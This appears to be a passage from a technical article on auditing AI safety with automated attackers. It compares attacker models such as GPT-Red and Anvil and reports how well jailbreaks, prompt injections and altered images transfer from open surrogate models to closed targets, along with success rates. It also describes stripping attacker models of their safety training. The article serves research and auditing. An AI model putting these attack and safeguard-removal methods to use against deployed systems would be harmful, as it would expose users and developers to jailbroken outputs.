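| Kimi K3 | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% |

An auditor limited to the three open-weight models, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi, would have found a success rate of 3% at most. Attacking itself may have given Argon an advantage here, but that can't fully explain the result, because Argon was also the best attacker against each of the other six targets, including the three open-weight models.

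Small differences between the attackers are not meaningful, because the paper gives two success rates for Gemini 3.8 Flash against Gemini 3.6 Flash, 89% in one comparison and 83% in another, with apparently the same settings. The researchers also turned off the defences that Google runs outside the model, so none of these rates applies to the finished product.

OpenAI says one advantage of training its most advanced models as attackers is that the attacks get stronger as those models improve. But if the attacker and the target both change between two audits, the auditor can't tell which one caused a change in the success rate. The auditor can separate the two effects by testing both the old and new targets with each attacker, old and new, as in the Gemini table.

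### When the attacker refuses

A safety-trained model can also be a bad attacker because it may refuse to write attack prompts. The loop then records a failed attack even though no attack prompt reached the target.

Suppose a willing attacker model would succeed on 60% of requests, but the auditor's attacker refuses 40% of them. If the refusals are unrelated to how hard the requests are, the measured success rate is $0.6 \times 0.6 = 36\%$. In practice, the attacker will probably refuse the most dangerous requests most often, so the audit will be least informative about the risks that matter most. A newer attacker model could lower the measured rate if it refuses more often.

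Panfilov and colleagues dealt with this by removing their attackers' safety training, which they call unlocking. They fine-tuned each model on a small set of examples. For all but the smallest models, most of these examples were harmful. At first, some unlocked models answered the harmful requests themselves instead of writing prompts for the target, so the researchers added ordinary instruction-following examples. No model's MMLU-Pro score changed by more than four percentage points. But some scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell by as much as 18 points, so unlocking may have made some attackers less effective.

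An auditor can unlock a model only with access to its weights or to a fine-tuning service that allows it. The alternative is to choose a model with weaker safety training, as GALA did, but such a model may also be less capable.

An attacker model that doesn't refuse harmful requests can still be bad at writing attacks. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B that no longer refused such requests, and it succeeded on only 14% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4.1. In the same study, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on 0.5% before any attack training, compared with 29% for the older and smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The newer model's rate may be low because it refused to write attacks, but success rates alone don't show whether an attacker refused or wrote a bad prompt. Auditors therefore need to report how often the attacker fails to produce a usable prompt, separately from its success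 rate.

### An attacker trained for the job

The capability gap uses a model's general ability as a measure of how well it attacks, but this measure can be unreliable for a model trained specifically to attack. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI used self-play to train a model of the same name, which started as a copy of GPT-5.5. GPT-Red earned rewards for successful attacks, while defender models earned rewards for resisting them and finishing their original tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models.

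OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a prompt injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. The company's summary, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human testers in 13%. GPT-5.5, without GPT-Red's extra training, did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without access to the target, and much better when it could test its attacks on the target first.

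GPT-Red could also test its attacks, so its lead over the single-attempt GPT-5.5 combines the effects of training and access. But it also beat GPT-5.5 when both made the same number of test queries, which shows that the training helped. If the training left their MMLU-Pro scores unchanged, the two models would be at the same point on Panfilov and colleagues' curve, but audits using them would give quite different results.

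The difference between attackers may appear only on hard tasks. In a separate test, Wallace and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red try to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios. The two made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. An auditor who compared attackers only on easy tasks might wrongly conclude that the choice of attacker doesn't matter.

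Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't better than people in every respect, since people may think of kinds of attack that it misses. Anthropic has also reported that its automated attacker, Anvil, outperformed people. According to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), Anvil found more serious attacks than human testers in 23 of 24 biosecurity tests and matched them in the other. In a test for leaks of a model's private reasoning, it needed 435 requests to find the first substantial leak, while human experts needed about 102,200.

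Outside auditors can't use GPT-Red, because OpenAI keeps it internal. They may therefore find fewer weaknesses than the developer already knows about.

OpenAI's own results are limited in a different way, because the company trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red and then tested it with GPT-Red. In the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks succeeded. This shows that GPT-5.6 resists GPT-Red well, but it may be less resistant to an attacker that uses different kinds of attacks.

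Wallace and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping some kinds of scenario, and the strongest half of one set of attacks, out of GPT-5.6's training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of the attacks in these held-out tests, which were deliberately hard but also used attacks from GPT-Red. It resisted all the attacks that people had written for the competition, although they had written them for earlier models. A stronger test would use a new attacker that had no part in the training and could adapt to GPT-5.6.

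### How a weaker model can be the better attacker

A more capable model is not always a better attacker. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) used eight attackers to test faithfulness, which is whether a model's answers stick to the information it was given. The best attacker was Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, which succeeded 10.3% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B and 13.0% against Llama 3.1 70B. The much larger Qwen2-72B succeeded 6.7% and 7.3% of the time. The two attackers' 95% confidence intervals don't overlap on either target, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

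The choice of attacker also affected which target looked safer. Six of the eight attackers succeeded less often against the 70B model than against the 8B model, but Phi-3.5-mini and Qwen2-72B succeeded more often. Most of these differences are small, but an auditor who used only Llama 3.1 70B as the attacker would have ranked the larger target as safer (a 2.9% success rate, compared with 4.2% for the smaller target), and one who used only Phi-3.5-mini would have ranked it as less safe.

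Training can make up for an attacker model's smaller size. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, attack training raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate against GPT-4.1 from 29% to 69.5% on HarmBench. The 14B version without this training reached only 33%. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their curve may not capture such gains, but note that attackers trained against one target often do poorly against newer ones.

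More attempts can also compensate for a weaker attacker. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. An attacker with a 10% chance per attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding within ten attempts. One with a 2% chance needs 52 attempts to reach the same 65%. But if the weaker attacker can't produce the kind of prompt that works for a particular request, its chance is zero and extra attempts won't help.

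An attacker's success also depends on how it uses its attempts. Wallace and colleagues found that, with the same attacker and number of queries, attempts that built on the target's earlier responses worked better than independent attempts, especially when there were many queries. Seeing the target's reasoning can help too. In one comparison by Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash had no successes against Gemini 4 Argon when Argon's reasoning was hidden, but succeeded in 8% of scenarios when it could read that reasoning.

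Notes from earlier attacks made an even larger difference. When Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked another copy of itself without any notes on successful strategies, it succeeded in 9% of scenarios. When it started with no notes but could add some after each success, it succeeded in 39%. The same change raised Gemini 4 Argon's success rate against Gemini 3.8 Flash from 65% to 95%.

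## Attack prompts prepared on one model and tried on another

An attacker model that adapts to its target has to query it many times, and the auditor pays for each query. The auditor can instead prepare the attack prompts on an open-weight surrogate and send only the finished prompts to the target, which can be cheaper. The surrogate also provides gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the model's output. Many powerful search methods need gradients, and the auditor can't get them from a closed model.

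Preparing attack prompts on a surrogate can greatly reduce the number of queries sent to the target. In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 169 kinds of threat and adjusted the prompts for each one 400 times on a surrogate, or about 68,000 times in all. Each target then had to answer only 338 finished prompts. But a prompt that breaks the surrogate may fail on the target, even if other prompts would break the target easily.

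### Similar models and shared weaknesses

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied when attacks transfer between models. They tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. The attacks were 10,329 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training), made by presenting each of 313 harmful requests in 33 ways. Every model answered every prompt ten times, and a judge model scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (harmful and useful). A prompt's strength on a model is the average score of its ten answers, and the prompt succeeds if at least one answer scores 0.5 or more.

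With 20 models, there are 380 ways to choose a surrogate and a different target. For each, Angell and colleagues calculated a transfer AUROC. This is the chance that a prompt that succeeds on the target was stronger on the surrogate than a prompt that fails on the target. They then averaged the two directions for each pair of models, leaving 190 distinct results.

To measure how similar two models are, they used 10,000 harmless instructions, so that the measure would not depend on when the models refuse. Each model turns an instruction into a list of numbers as it processes it, and the researchers read this list about 80% of the way through the model's layers. They linked each instruction to the 100 others with the closest lists. If $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the sets of links in models A and B, the similarity is

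$$\frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|},$$

the number of links found in both models divided by the number found in at least one.

Suppose four instructions ask for a bread recipe, a soup recipe, a program that sorts names and a program that scales recipes, and each is linked to its one nearest neighbour. In model A, the two recipes are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are the two programs. Model B has the same links, except that the recipe-scaling program is closest to the bread recipe. The models share three of the five distinct links found across both, so their similarity is 0.6.

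Angell and colleagues found that highly similar models never had a low transfer AUROC, while dissimilar models had anything from low to high. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the AUROC rose more steadily with similarity, but only six models were that large, giving 15 distinct pairs.

Dissimilar models can have a high transfer AUROC because some jailbreaks are weak against almost every model and others are strong against many. Any two models will therefore be partly alike in which prompts work on them. AUROC can also be high when few prompts work. If 1,000 of the prompts work on one target and only 50 work on another, both targets can have an AUROC of 1, as long as the prompts that work are the ones that were strongest on the surrogate.

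### What a failed transfer means

If strong prompts fail on a target that is very similar to the surrogate, that is evidence that the target resists those attacks better than the surrogate does. If the target is dissimilar, it may be robust or may have weaknesses that the surrogate doesn't share.

Suppose an auditor thinks a target is equally likely to be robust or vulnerable. A prompt that works well on the surrogate has a 10% chance of breaking a robust target. Its chance of breaking a vulnerable target is 90% if the surrogate and target are similar and 40% if they are not. If the prompt fails once, the probability that the target is robust rises from 50% to 90% if the models are similar, but only to 60% if they are not.

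An auditor of a closed model usually can't tell which case applies, because this similarity measure requires access to the internal activity of both models. Unless the developer calculates the similarity, the auditor has to treat a failed transfer as weak evidence that the closed model is robust, although a successful transfer still proves that it has a weakness, however different the two models are.

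A single answer from the target is also not enough to establish a failure. For nearly one in five prompts in Angell and colleagues' tests, ten answers from the same model ranged from the lowest possible score to the highest.

### Making a surrogate more similar to its target

Similar models may have similar training data or safety training, which could explain why the same attacks work on both. To test whether similarity itself matters, Angell and colleagues trained three surrogates to imitate targets from other families. They trained each surrogate on its target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also included some of the surrogate's own refusals to preserve its safety training, but never used the target's answers to harmful requests.

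The training made all three surrogates more similar to their targets. The similarity between Qwen2.5-14B and its target, Gemma 2 27B, rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the number of neighbours they shared, out of 100 for each instruction, rose from about 44 to about 59. Transfer also improved for all three pairs, both for the fixed set of jailbreaks and for new attacks prepared on the trained surrogates.

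This is better evidence of a causal link than the correlation across 20 models, because the researchers changed the surrogate and left the target unchanged. But the training may have changed more than the surrogate's similarity to the target. The test counted only prompts that were strong on the surrogate. If training made the surrogate harder to break, the prompts that still qualified would be stronger and might transfer better to any target. Training the surrogate on a third model's answers would show whether it matters that the answers come from the target.

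The similarity figures may also be too high. The 10,000 instructions used to measure similarity came from the same collection as the 52,000 used in training. If Angell and colleagues reused those 10,000 for this test, the surrogates had already trained on the target's answers to them. Similarity and transfer didn't rise at the same pace during training, perhaps because the measure uses only one layer of the model.

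Training a surrogate on answers from a model in its own family barely changed how similar the two models were. This method therefore seems most useful when the auditor has no surrogate from the target's family, as is common with closed models.

### Two training runs on the same data

Even a surrogate with the same architecture, training data and safety training can have different weaknesses from the target model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 models with 1 billion parameters each. They pre-trained three models on each of 25 datasets, then safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders. They then measured how often each model failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreaks.

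| What the two models share | Correlation of their results, prompt by prompt | Reliable prompts that are also reliable on the other model | Success of the first model's strongest prompts on the other model, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training run and data | 0.984 | 75.0% | 99% |
| Data only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 93% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 92% |

A prompt counts as reliable if the model refuses it at most 10% of the time. The last column covers the 10% of prompts that worked best on the first model.

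Which prompts worked depended much more on the pre-training run than on the data. Out of 91 attack templates, the best one on one model was also the best on the other in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs with the same data. An auditor who keeps only the best template from a surrogate may therefore miss the target's main weakness. A large batch of strong prompts is safer, since it kept over 90% of its effect even between models that shared neither the run nor the data.

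These figures may be optimistic for an audit of a closed model, whose architecture and safety training usually differ from the surrogate's. The models were also very small, and the judge often missed refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 53%, which Chang and colleagues corrected to 28% after checking a sample. In their own labels for 1,200 answers from four models, models from the same pre-training run still agreed more than models from different runs.

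The best surrogate may therefore be the model that the target came from. If a company fine-tunes an open-weight model, the auditor can prepare attacks on the original. But Chang and colleagues changed only the order of the safety examples within a run, and a company's fine-tuning could change the target's weaknesses much more than reordering does.

### Attacks from weaker and stronger models

Transfer also depends on how robust the surrogate is. In a public competition, 464 people attacked 13 models with prompt injections. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 2,679 of the successful attacks and reran them on the same 13 models and two others.

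The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Of the attacks that had broken the open-weight Qwen3 VL 235B, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% worked on more vulnerable models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the same pattern from an earlier competition, and that models from the same developer tended to have similar weaknesses.

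Auditors often prepare attacks on an open-weight surrogate model that is less robust than the closed target. If those attacks fail on the target, it may be because the surrogate was too easy to require stronger ones. A more robust surrogate might produce fewer successful prompts but a better test of the target.

The competition results may overstate how well attacks transfer, because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another. Many attacks also failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the model they had originally broken. Auditors should therefore rerun their prompts on the surrogate before comparing results. If 60% work again on the surrogate and 30% work on the target, the success rate on the target is half that on the surrogate. Without the rerun, it would look like less than a third.

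### Why transfer rates don't rank models by safety

Wu and colleagues prepared attack prompts on a surrogate model, Qwen2.5-14B, and tried them on models from many developers. On average, the prompts succeeded 17.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, 20.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29.5% on GPT-4.1 and 36.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates for open-weight models varied widely, with 31.7% for Dolphin-2.9-Llama3.1-8B, 43.9% for Gemma-3-9B and 67.7% for OpenChat-3.6-8B.

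The targets differ in several ways at once, so these rates alone don't show which is safer. Claude may have better safety training than Gemma, it may be less similar to Qwen, or a filter outside the model may have blocked some prompts. Wu and colleagues say their experiments don't separate these explanations.

For eleven open-weight models of similar size, they also report how often the prompts worked before any preparation, and how often they worked when prepared on the target itself:

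| Target | Unprepared prompts | Prepared on Qwen2.5-14B | Prepared on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6B | 22.3% | 40.7% | 50.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.4% | 41.2% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.8% | 41.9% | 50.6% |
| Gemma-3-9B | 15.7% | 43.9% | 52.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 24.1% | 44.4% | 42.5% |
| Dolphin-2.2.1-Mistral-7B | 29.4% | 50.9% | 58.2% |
| Yi-6B | 33.8% | 56.3% | 57.8% |
| Zephyr-7B | 35.2% | 60.5% | 44.8% |
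| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.4% | 60.6% | 63.4% |
| OpenChat-3.5-7B | 38.4% | 63.2% | 67.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 39.6% | 64.8% | 46.8% |

The models rank very differently under transferred attacks than under direct ones. Vicuna looks the least safe of the eleven with prompts prepared on Qwen, but the third safest with prompts prepared on Vicuna itself. The rank correlation between the last two columns is only about 0.2.

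The transfer results follow the results for unprepared prompts much more closely, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. Preparing the prompts on Qwen2.5-14B raised the attack success rate by 18 to 28 percentage points on every target, so most of the differences between targets existed before the surrogate had any effect. The gains were 23 and 25 points on the two Qwen targets and averaged 23 on the other nine, so belonging to the surrogate's family made little difference to how often the prompts worked. This doesn't contradict Angell and colleagues, whose AUROC measures which prompts work, not how many.

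Direct attacks don't give a definitive ranking either. Prompts prepared on Qwen worked better on Vicuna, Zephyr and Mistral than prompts prepared on those models themselves, so the direct search missed some of their weaknesses.

Success on the surrogate also poorly predicted which prompts would transfer. Wu and colleagues prepared one set of prompts to be as effective as possible and another to find points where small changes would flip the outcome. In a matched test on the surrogate, the first set succeeded 64.5% of the time and the second 58.0%. But the second set did better on every reported target, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it succeeded 25.5% of the time, compared with 16.1% for the first. Wu and colleagues suggest that the most effective prompts may exploit quirks of the surrogate. Angell and colleagues' fixed set of jailbreaks would be less prone to this, which may be why strength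 predicted transfer better in their tests.

No comparable figures for unprepared prompts are available for the closed models, and the way a company deploys a model could explain much of the difference. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) tested one small Gemma model with 100 different system prompts, the instructions that a company puts before the user's message. The same attacks succeeded between 22% and 80% of the time, depending on the system prompt. Attacks that an auditor prepares on an open-weight model could therefore succeed at quite different rates on a product built on that same model.

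Preparing the prompts on a second surrogate, such as a Llama model, would show how much the ranking of the targets depends on Qwen. If the ranking stayed the same, the choice of surrogate would be a less likely explanation for it, but the auditor still wouldn't know whether safety training or an outside filter was responsible.

### Predicting susceptibility from behaviour

Helm and colleagues measured how similar models are from their answers alone, which also works for closed models. They sent the same prompts to 82 models from 24 providers and passed the answers through an encoder. If $\mu_A(j)$ is the average of the encoder's output for model A's answers to prompt $j$, the distance between models A and B over $m$ prompts is

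$$D(A,B) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert \mu_A(j)-\mu_B(j)\rVert^2}.$$

The distance between two models is small when they give similar answers to every prompt. Helm and colleagues used these distances to place the models on a map, usually with eight dimensions, and predicted a new model's attack success rate from the positions and known rates of models already tested.

They evaluated the predictions on 79 models, repeatedly choosing 50 at random as the known models and making predictions for the other 29. One task was to pick out the most susceptible quarter. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a method finds most of the susceptible models with few false alarms. Random guessing scores about 0.25 and a perfect method scores 1.

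With 50 prompts, distance alone scored 0.87. Combining it with the target's success rate on those prompts raised the score to 0.94, with about 98% fewer prompts than the full test of 2,622. But the success rate had 84% of the weight in the combined prediction on average. Distance was more useful with very few prompts. With five, it scored 0.67, compared with 0.59 for the target's success rate.

With five or more prompts, the combined method predicted success rates more accurately than the average success rate of other models from the same provider did. A simple statistical model that accounts for each prompt's difficulty did better than distance alone with ten or more prompts, and adding distance to it improved the predictions further.

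Harmless prompts worked about as well as a typical category of harmful ones for placing models on the map, so an auditor might be able to estimate susceptibility without sending the target any harmful requests. But the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones in wording or style, so they may have revealed which models refuse too readily. Ordinary questions about cooking or history might be less informative.

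The predictions changed little when Helm and colleagues tried four other encoders, but the attack success rates depended heavily on the judge. The average rate was 51% with a judge that looked for refusal phrases and 23% with one built on GPT-4o-mini. The two judges ranked the models similarly (correlation 0.87), so an auditor can trust a predicted ranking more than a predicted rate.

The method predicts the average result for a fixed set of attacks, but not which prompts will transfer or how well the target would resist an attacker that adapts to it. It may also work poorly for unusual targets. When Helm and colleagues grouped the 82 models by distance, 67 fell into one large group, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two other models with very low attack success rates formed a small one. A new model like those three would have few close neighbours from which to predict its susceptibility.

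## Image encoders in robustness and memorization tests

Many language models also accept pictures, so an auditor can use pictures to attack them. As with text, the auditor can prepare the attack on an open model, the surrogate, and then send it to a closed one. The surrogate is often just an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers. Auditors also use image encoders to decide whether an image generator has copied a training picture. The results of both kinds of test can depend on which encoder the auditor chooses.

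### How vision-language models read pictures

The best-known image encoder is part of CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. OpenAI trained it together with a text encoder on captioned pictures, so that a picture and its caption get similar lists of numbers. The usual measure of how similar two lists $u$ and $v$ are is the cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

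The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96.

Many vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, have three parts: an image encoder, a language model, and a connector that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can process alongside words. According to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), the open models LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use the same version of the CLIP image encoder, while BLIP-2 uses a related encoder, EVA-CLIP, and InternVL3 uses InternViT. An auditor who prepares a picture on CLIP may therefore be using part of LLaVA itself, but only a substitute for InternVL3's encoder. Developers of closed models seldom say which encoder their models use.

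### Image jailbreaks that did not transfer

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied whether a single picture could make many models give harmful answers. They used more than 40 open-weight models and designed each picture to work with a wide range of harmful requests. Claude 3 Opus graded how harmful and useful the answers were.

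Every picture broke the model it was prepared on, but had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or the same language model. The researchers then prepared pictures on eight models at once, and each picture broke all eight but no model outside the group.

A picture prepared on one model worked on another only when the two were nearly identical, and usually less well. Four models started with the same encoder, language model and connector and differed only in their additional training data. A picture prepared on one of them raised the score for harmful answers on the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the original model. Another model started with the same parts but went through two stages of training instead of one, and the picture didn't work on it at all. A picture prepared on eight near-identical models brought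 the score on most targets close to the maximum, but still had no effect on the two-stage model.

These failed transfers don't show that the models are robust, because Schaeffer and colleagues broke every model they attacked directly. They also didn't rule out transferable image jailbreaks, and later work found some. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) used one surrogate and got harmful answers to 71% of requests from five other open models, compared with 41% without an attack. On three small closed models, the rate was 32%, compared with 20% without an attack. An older attack, which presents the request as text inside a picture and needs no surrogate, averaged 67% on the same five open models. It requires a new picture for each request, but its result doesn't depend on an encoder the auditor chose.

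### Why text attacks transferred between similar models

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, used text instead of pictures to attack 16 vision-language models from the collection that the earlier study had mainly used. They prepared each attack on two models and tried it on the other 14. Success rates ranged from zero to 100%, so text attacks could transfer where picture attacks had failed. The researchers' explanation is that all the models receive the same words, but each connector turns pictures into numbers differently.

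Two networks can have different internal numbers and still give the same output for every input. Suppose one network has internal numbers $\phi(x)$ for an input $x$ and outputs $w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $w$ is a list of weights. A second network has internal numbers $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and weights $Q^{T}w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. The two changes cancel, so the outputs are identical and any attack on the input works equally well on both networks.

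An attack that instead adds $\delta$ to the internal numbers changes the first network's output by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$. Suppose $w$ and $\delta$ are both (1, 0) and $Q$ is a quarter turn. Then $Q\delta$ is (0, 1), so the first output changes by 1 and the second doesn't change.

If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the ratio of the second change to the first has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{H}$, or about 0.016 when $H$ is 4,096. An attack designed for the first network would typically have less than 2% as much effect on the second, and would push the output in the wrong direction half the time.

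Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models differ by more than a rotation, but their experiments fit the explanation. No two of the vision-language models they compared had similar numbers just after the connector. Attacks did transfer when the researchers prepared them directly on those numbers, using only the language model. The explanation also fits the earlier results, in which sharing an encoder wasn't enough for transfer and the two-stage training that blocked transfer had changed how the connector developed.

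### Making a model describe the wrong picture

In the year after Schaeffer and colleagues published their results, *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reported success rates above 90% on three of OpenAI's closed models. The attack was meant to make the target describe one picture as if it were another, rather than give harmful answers. Li, Zhao and colleagues used three versions of CLIP as surrogates to alter the first picture slightly.

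The target described both the altered picture and the picture it was supposed to resemble. A judge model rated the similarity of the two descriptions, and any rating above 0.3 counted as a success. As a stricter test, the researchers listed keywords for each intended picture, such as "kid, eating, cake", and checked how many appeared in the target's description. The main results come from 100 pictures:

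| Target | Success rate | All keywords matched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 13% |
| o1 | 94% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 11% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 3% |

An attack that makes a model misdescribe a picture probably transfers more easily than one that makes it give a harmful answer. If the altered picture misleads the target's encoder, the rest of the model can work normally and still give the wrong description. To produce a harmful answer, the picture has to steer the language model through a connector that differs from the surrogate's.

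The 95% for GPT-4o shows that small changes to a picture can make the model describe it wrongly, which matters for software that acts on images. Neither this result nor the failed jailbreaks of Schaeffer and colleagues measures robustness to image attacks in general, because the first doesn't show that pictures can make GPT-4o give harmful answers, and the second doesn't show that the models they tested would describe altered pictures correctly.

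The success rate also depends on how much the auditor may change the picture. The table's figures are for a limit of 16 on the change to each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255. On GPT-4o, the success rate was 82% with a limit of 8 and 26% with a limit of 4.

The definition of success can matter even more. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) tested altered pictures meant to make four open models include a chosen message in their answers. The pictures changed 66.4% of 6,615 answers, but only 0.76% contained anything related to the message, and only two contained it word for word. An auditor could report a success rate of 66% or below 1% from the same answers.

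Even the 66.4% average is misleading, because a third of the answers came from BLIP-2 and none of those changed, while more than 99% of the other models' answers did. BLIP-2 was one of the surrogates for some of the pictures, so including the target among the surrogates doesn't guarantee that an attack will work on it. Liu and Lao suggest several possible reasons, including the low resolution at which BLIP-2 reads pictures and the use of a separate CLIP encoder in a later step of preparing them.

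### Newer targets and more varied surrogates

As with transferred text prompts, these rates don't show which company's models are safer, and they can change quickly from one generation of models to the next. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, tested the 2025 method again and compared it with an improved one:

| Target | 2025 method, CLIP surrogates | Improved method, CLIP surrogates | Improved method, CLIP and two other surrogates |
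|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 73% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | 99% |

OpenAI's models were much easier to mislead than Claude with the 2025 method, but Claude was easier to mislead in the later study. OpenAI may have made its models more resistant, or one or both companies may have switched to a different kind of encoder. The judge model also changed between the studies.

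The last column adds two surrogates from outside the CLIP family, DINOv2 and a small InternVL3 model. With the same method, they raised the success rate on the two OpenAI models by 13 and 14 percentage points. An auditor who used only CLIP would have made both models look safer. The extra surrogates made little difference for Claude Sonnet 5.5, since the rate was already 97%.

According to *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), existing attacks have limited success against advanced closed models partly because they rely on features specific to the surrogate. Using varied surrogates should reduce this reliance, because an image that misleads several encoders can't depend on features specific to one of them.

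### One surrogate compared with several

Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, measured this effect with yet another goal. They built 200 simulated shopping screens, each with a cheap and an expensive product, and altered the picture of the expensive one to make a model choose it despite instructions to keep the price low. Without an attack, GPT-4o chose the expensive product 2% of the time. With altered pictures, the rate depended on the surrogates:

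| Surrogates | Success rate on GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 13% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 16% |
| Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.6 | 41% |
| The same two, plus MiniGPT-4 | 43% |
| Full set, including InternVL | 45% |

An auditor who prepared one picture on each of the first two surrogates and tried both would have succeeded on at most 29% of the screens, even if the successes never overlapped. A single picture prepared on both surrogates succeeded on 41%, so it must have worked on some screens where neither separate picture did, perhaps because it relied on features that both surrogates shared with GPT-4o.

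The gains after the second surrogate are too small to interpret. Two percentage points is only four screens out of 200, and Qian and Kang call their figures descriptive and rounded. The test was also simpler than real shopping. The model saw one screen and chose where to click, and the researchers knew the screen's layout when they altered the picture.

Adding surrogates helped here but not when Schaeffer and colleagues combined eight dissimilar models. The attacks' different goals may explain this. A model can choose the wrong product because its encoder misrepresents a picture, an error other encoders may share, while a jailbreak has to control what the language model writes.

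Qian and Kang also tested their attack on different encoders, in a check they call preliminary. It succeeded 82% of the time on CLIP, 52% on EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. Their direct attack on a shopping agent built on Qwen-VL, one of the surrogates, also had an 82% success rate. If the CLIP figure comes from that attack, some of the drop on the other encoders reflects the difference between direct and transferred attacks rather than between encoders.

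If the drop comes from the encoders, an auditor who used CLIP-based surrogates would conclude that a target with InternViT was half as vulnerable as one with CLIP. Images prepared on InternViT might reverse that ranking, and the auditor could check this with a swap test.

### Deciding whether an image generator has copied a picture

In memorization tests, encoders help answer whether an image generator has reproduced a picture from its training data. Comparing the pixels directly would miss a copy that the generator had cropped or recoloured. The auditor instead passes the generated picture $g$ and every picture $x$ in a collection $D$ through an encoder $E$, and finds the closest match:

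$$s(g)=\max_{x\in D}\cos\big(E(g),E(x)\big).$$

If $s(g)$ is above a chosen threshold, the auditor treats $g$ as a possible copy. An outside auditor without the training data can still test a smaller collection, such as one photographer's work.

Encoders differ in what they treat as similar. CLIP learned from captions, so it may give a high score to two different photographs of the same landmark. DINO learned without captions, by matching different views of the same picture. The developers of SSCD trained it specifically to recognise edited copies. Suppose an auditor scores three generated pictures with two encoders and gets these results:

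| Generated picture | Encoder trained on captions | Encoder trained to detect copies |
|---|---|---|
| Cropped copy of a training photograph | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| New view of a landmark in the training data | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| Unrelated picture | 0.40 | 0.05 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the first encoder flags two pictures and the second flags only the real copy. At 0.9, the first encoder flags only the copy and the second flags nothing. Both encoders can separate the copy from the other two pictures, but they need different thresholds. A reported copying rate therefore means little unless the auditor names both the encoder and the threshold.

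The auditor can choose a threshold by running a null-target check on a generator that never trained on the collection and picking a value that almost none of its pictures exceed. This generator should produce the same kinds of pictures as the target, because a threshold set on landscapes may flag too many portraits.

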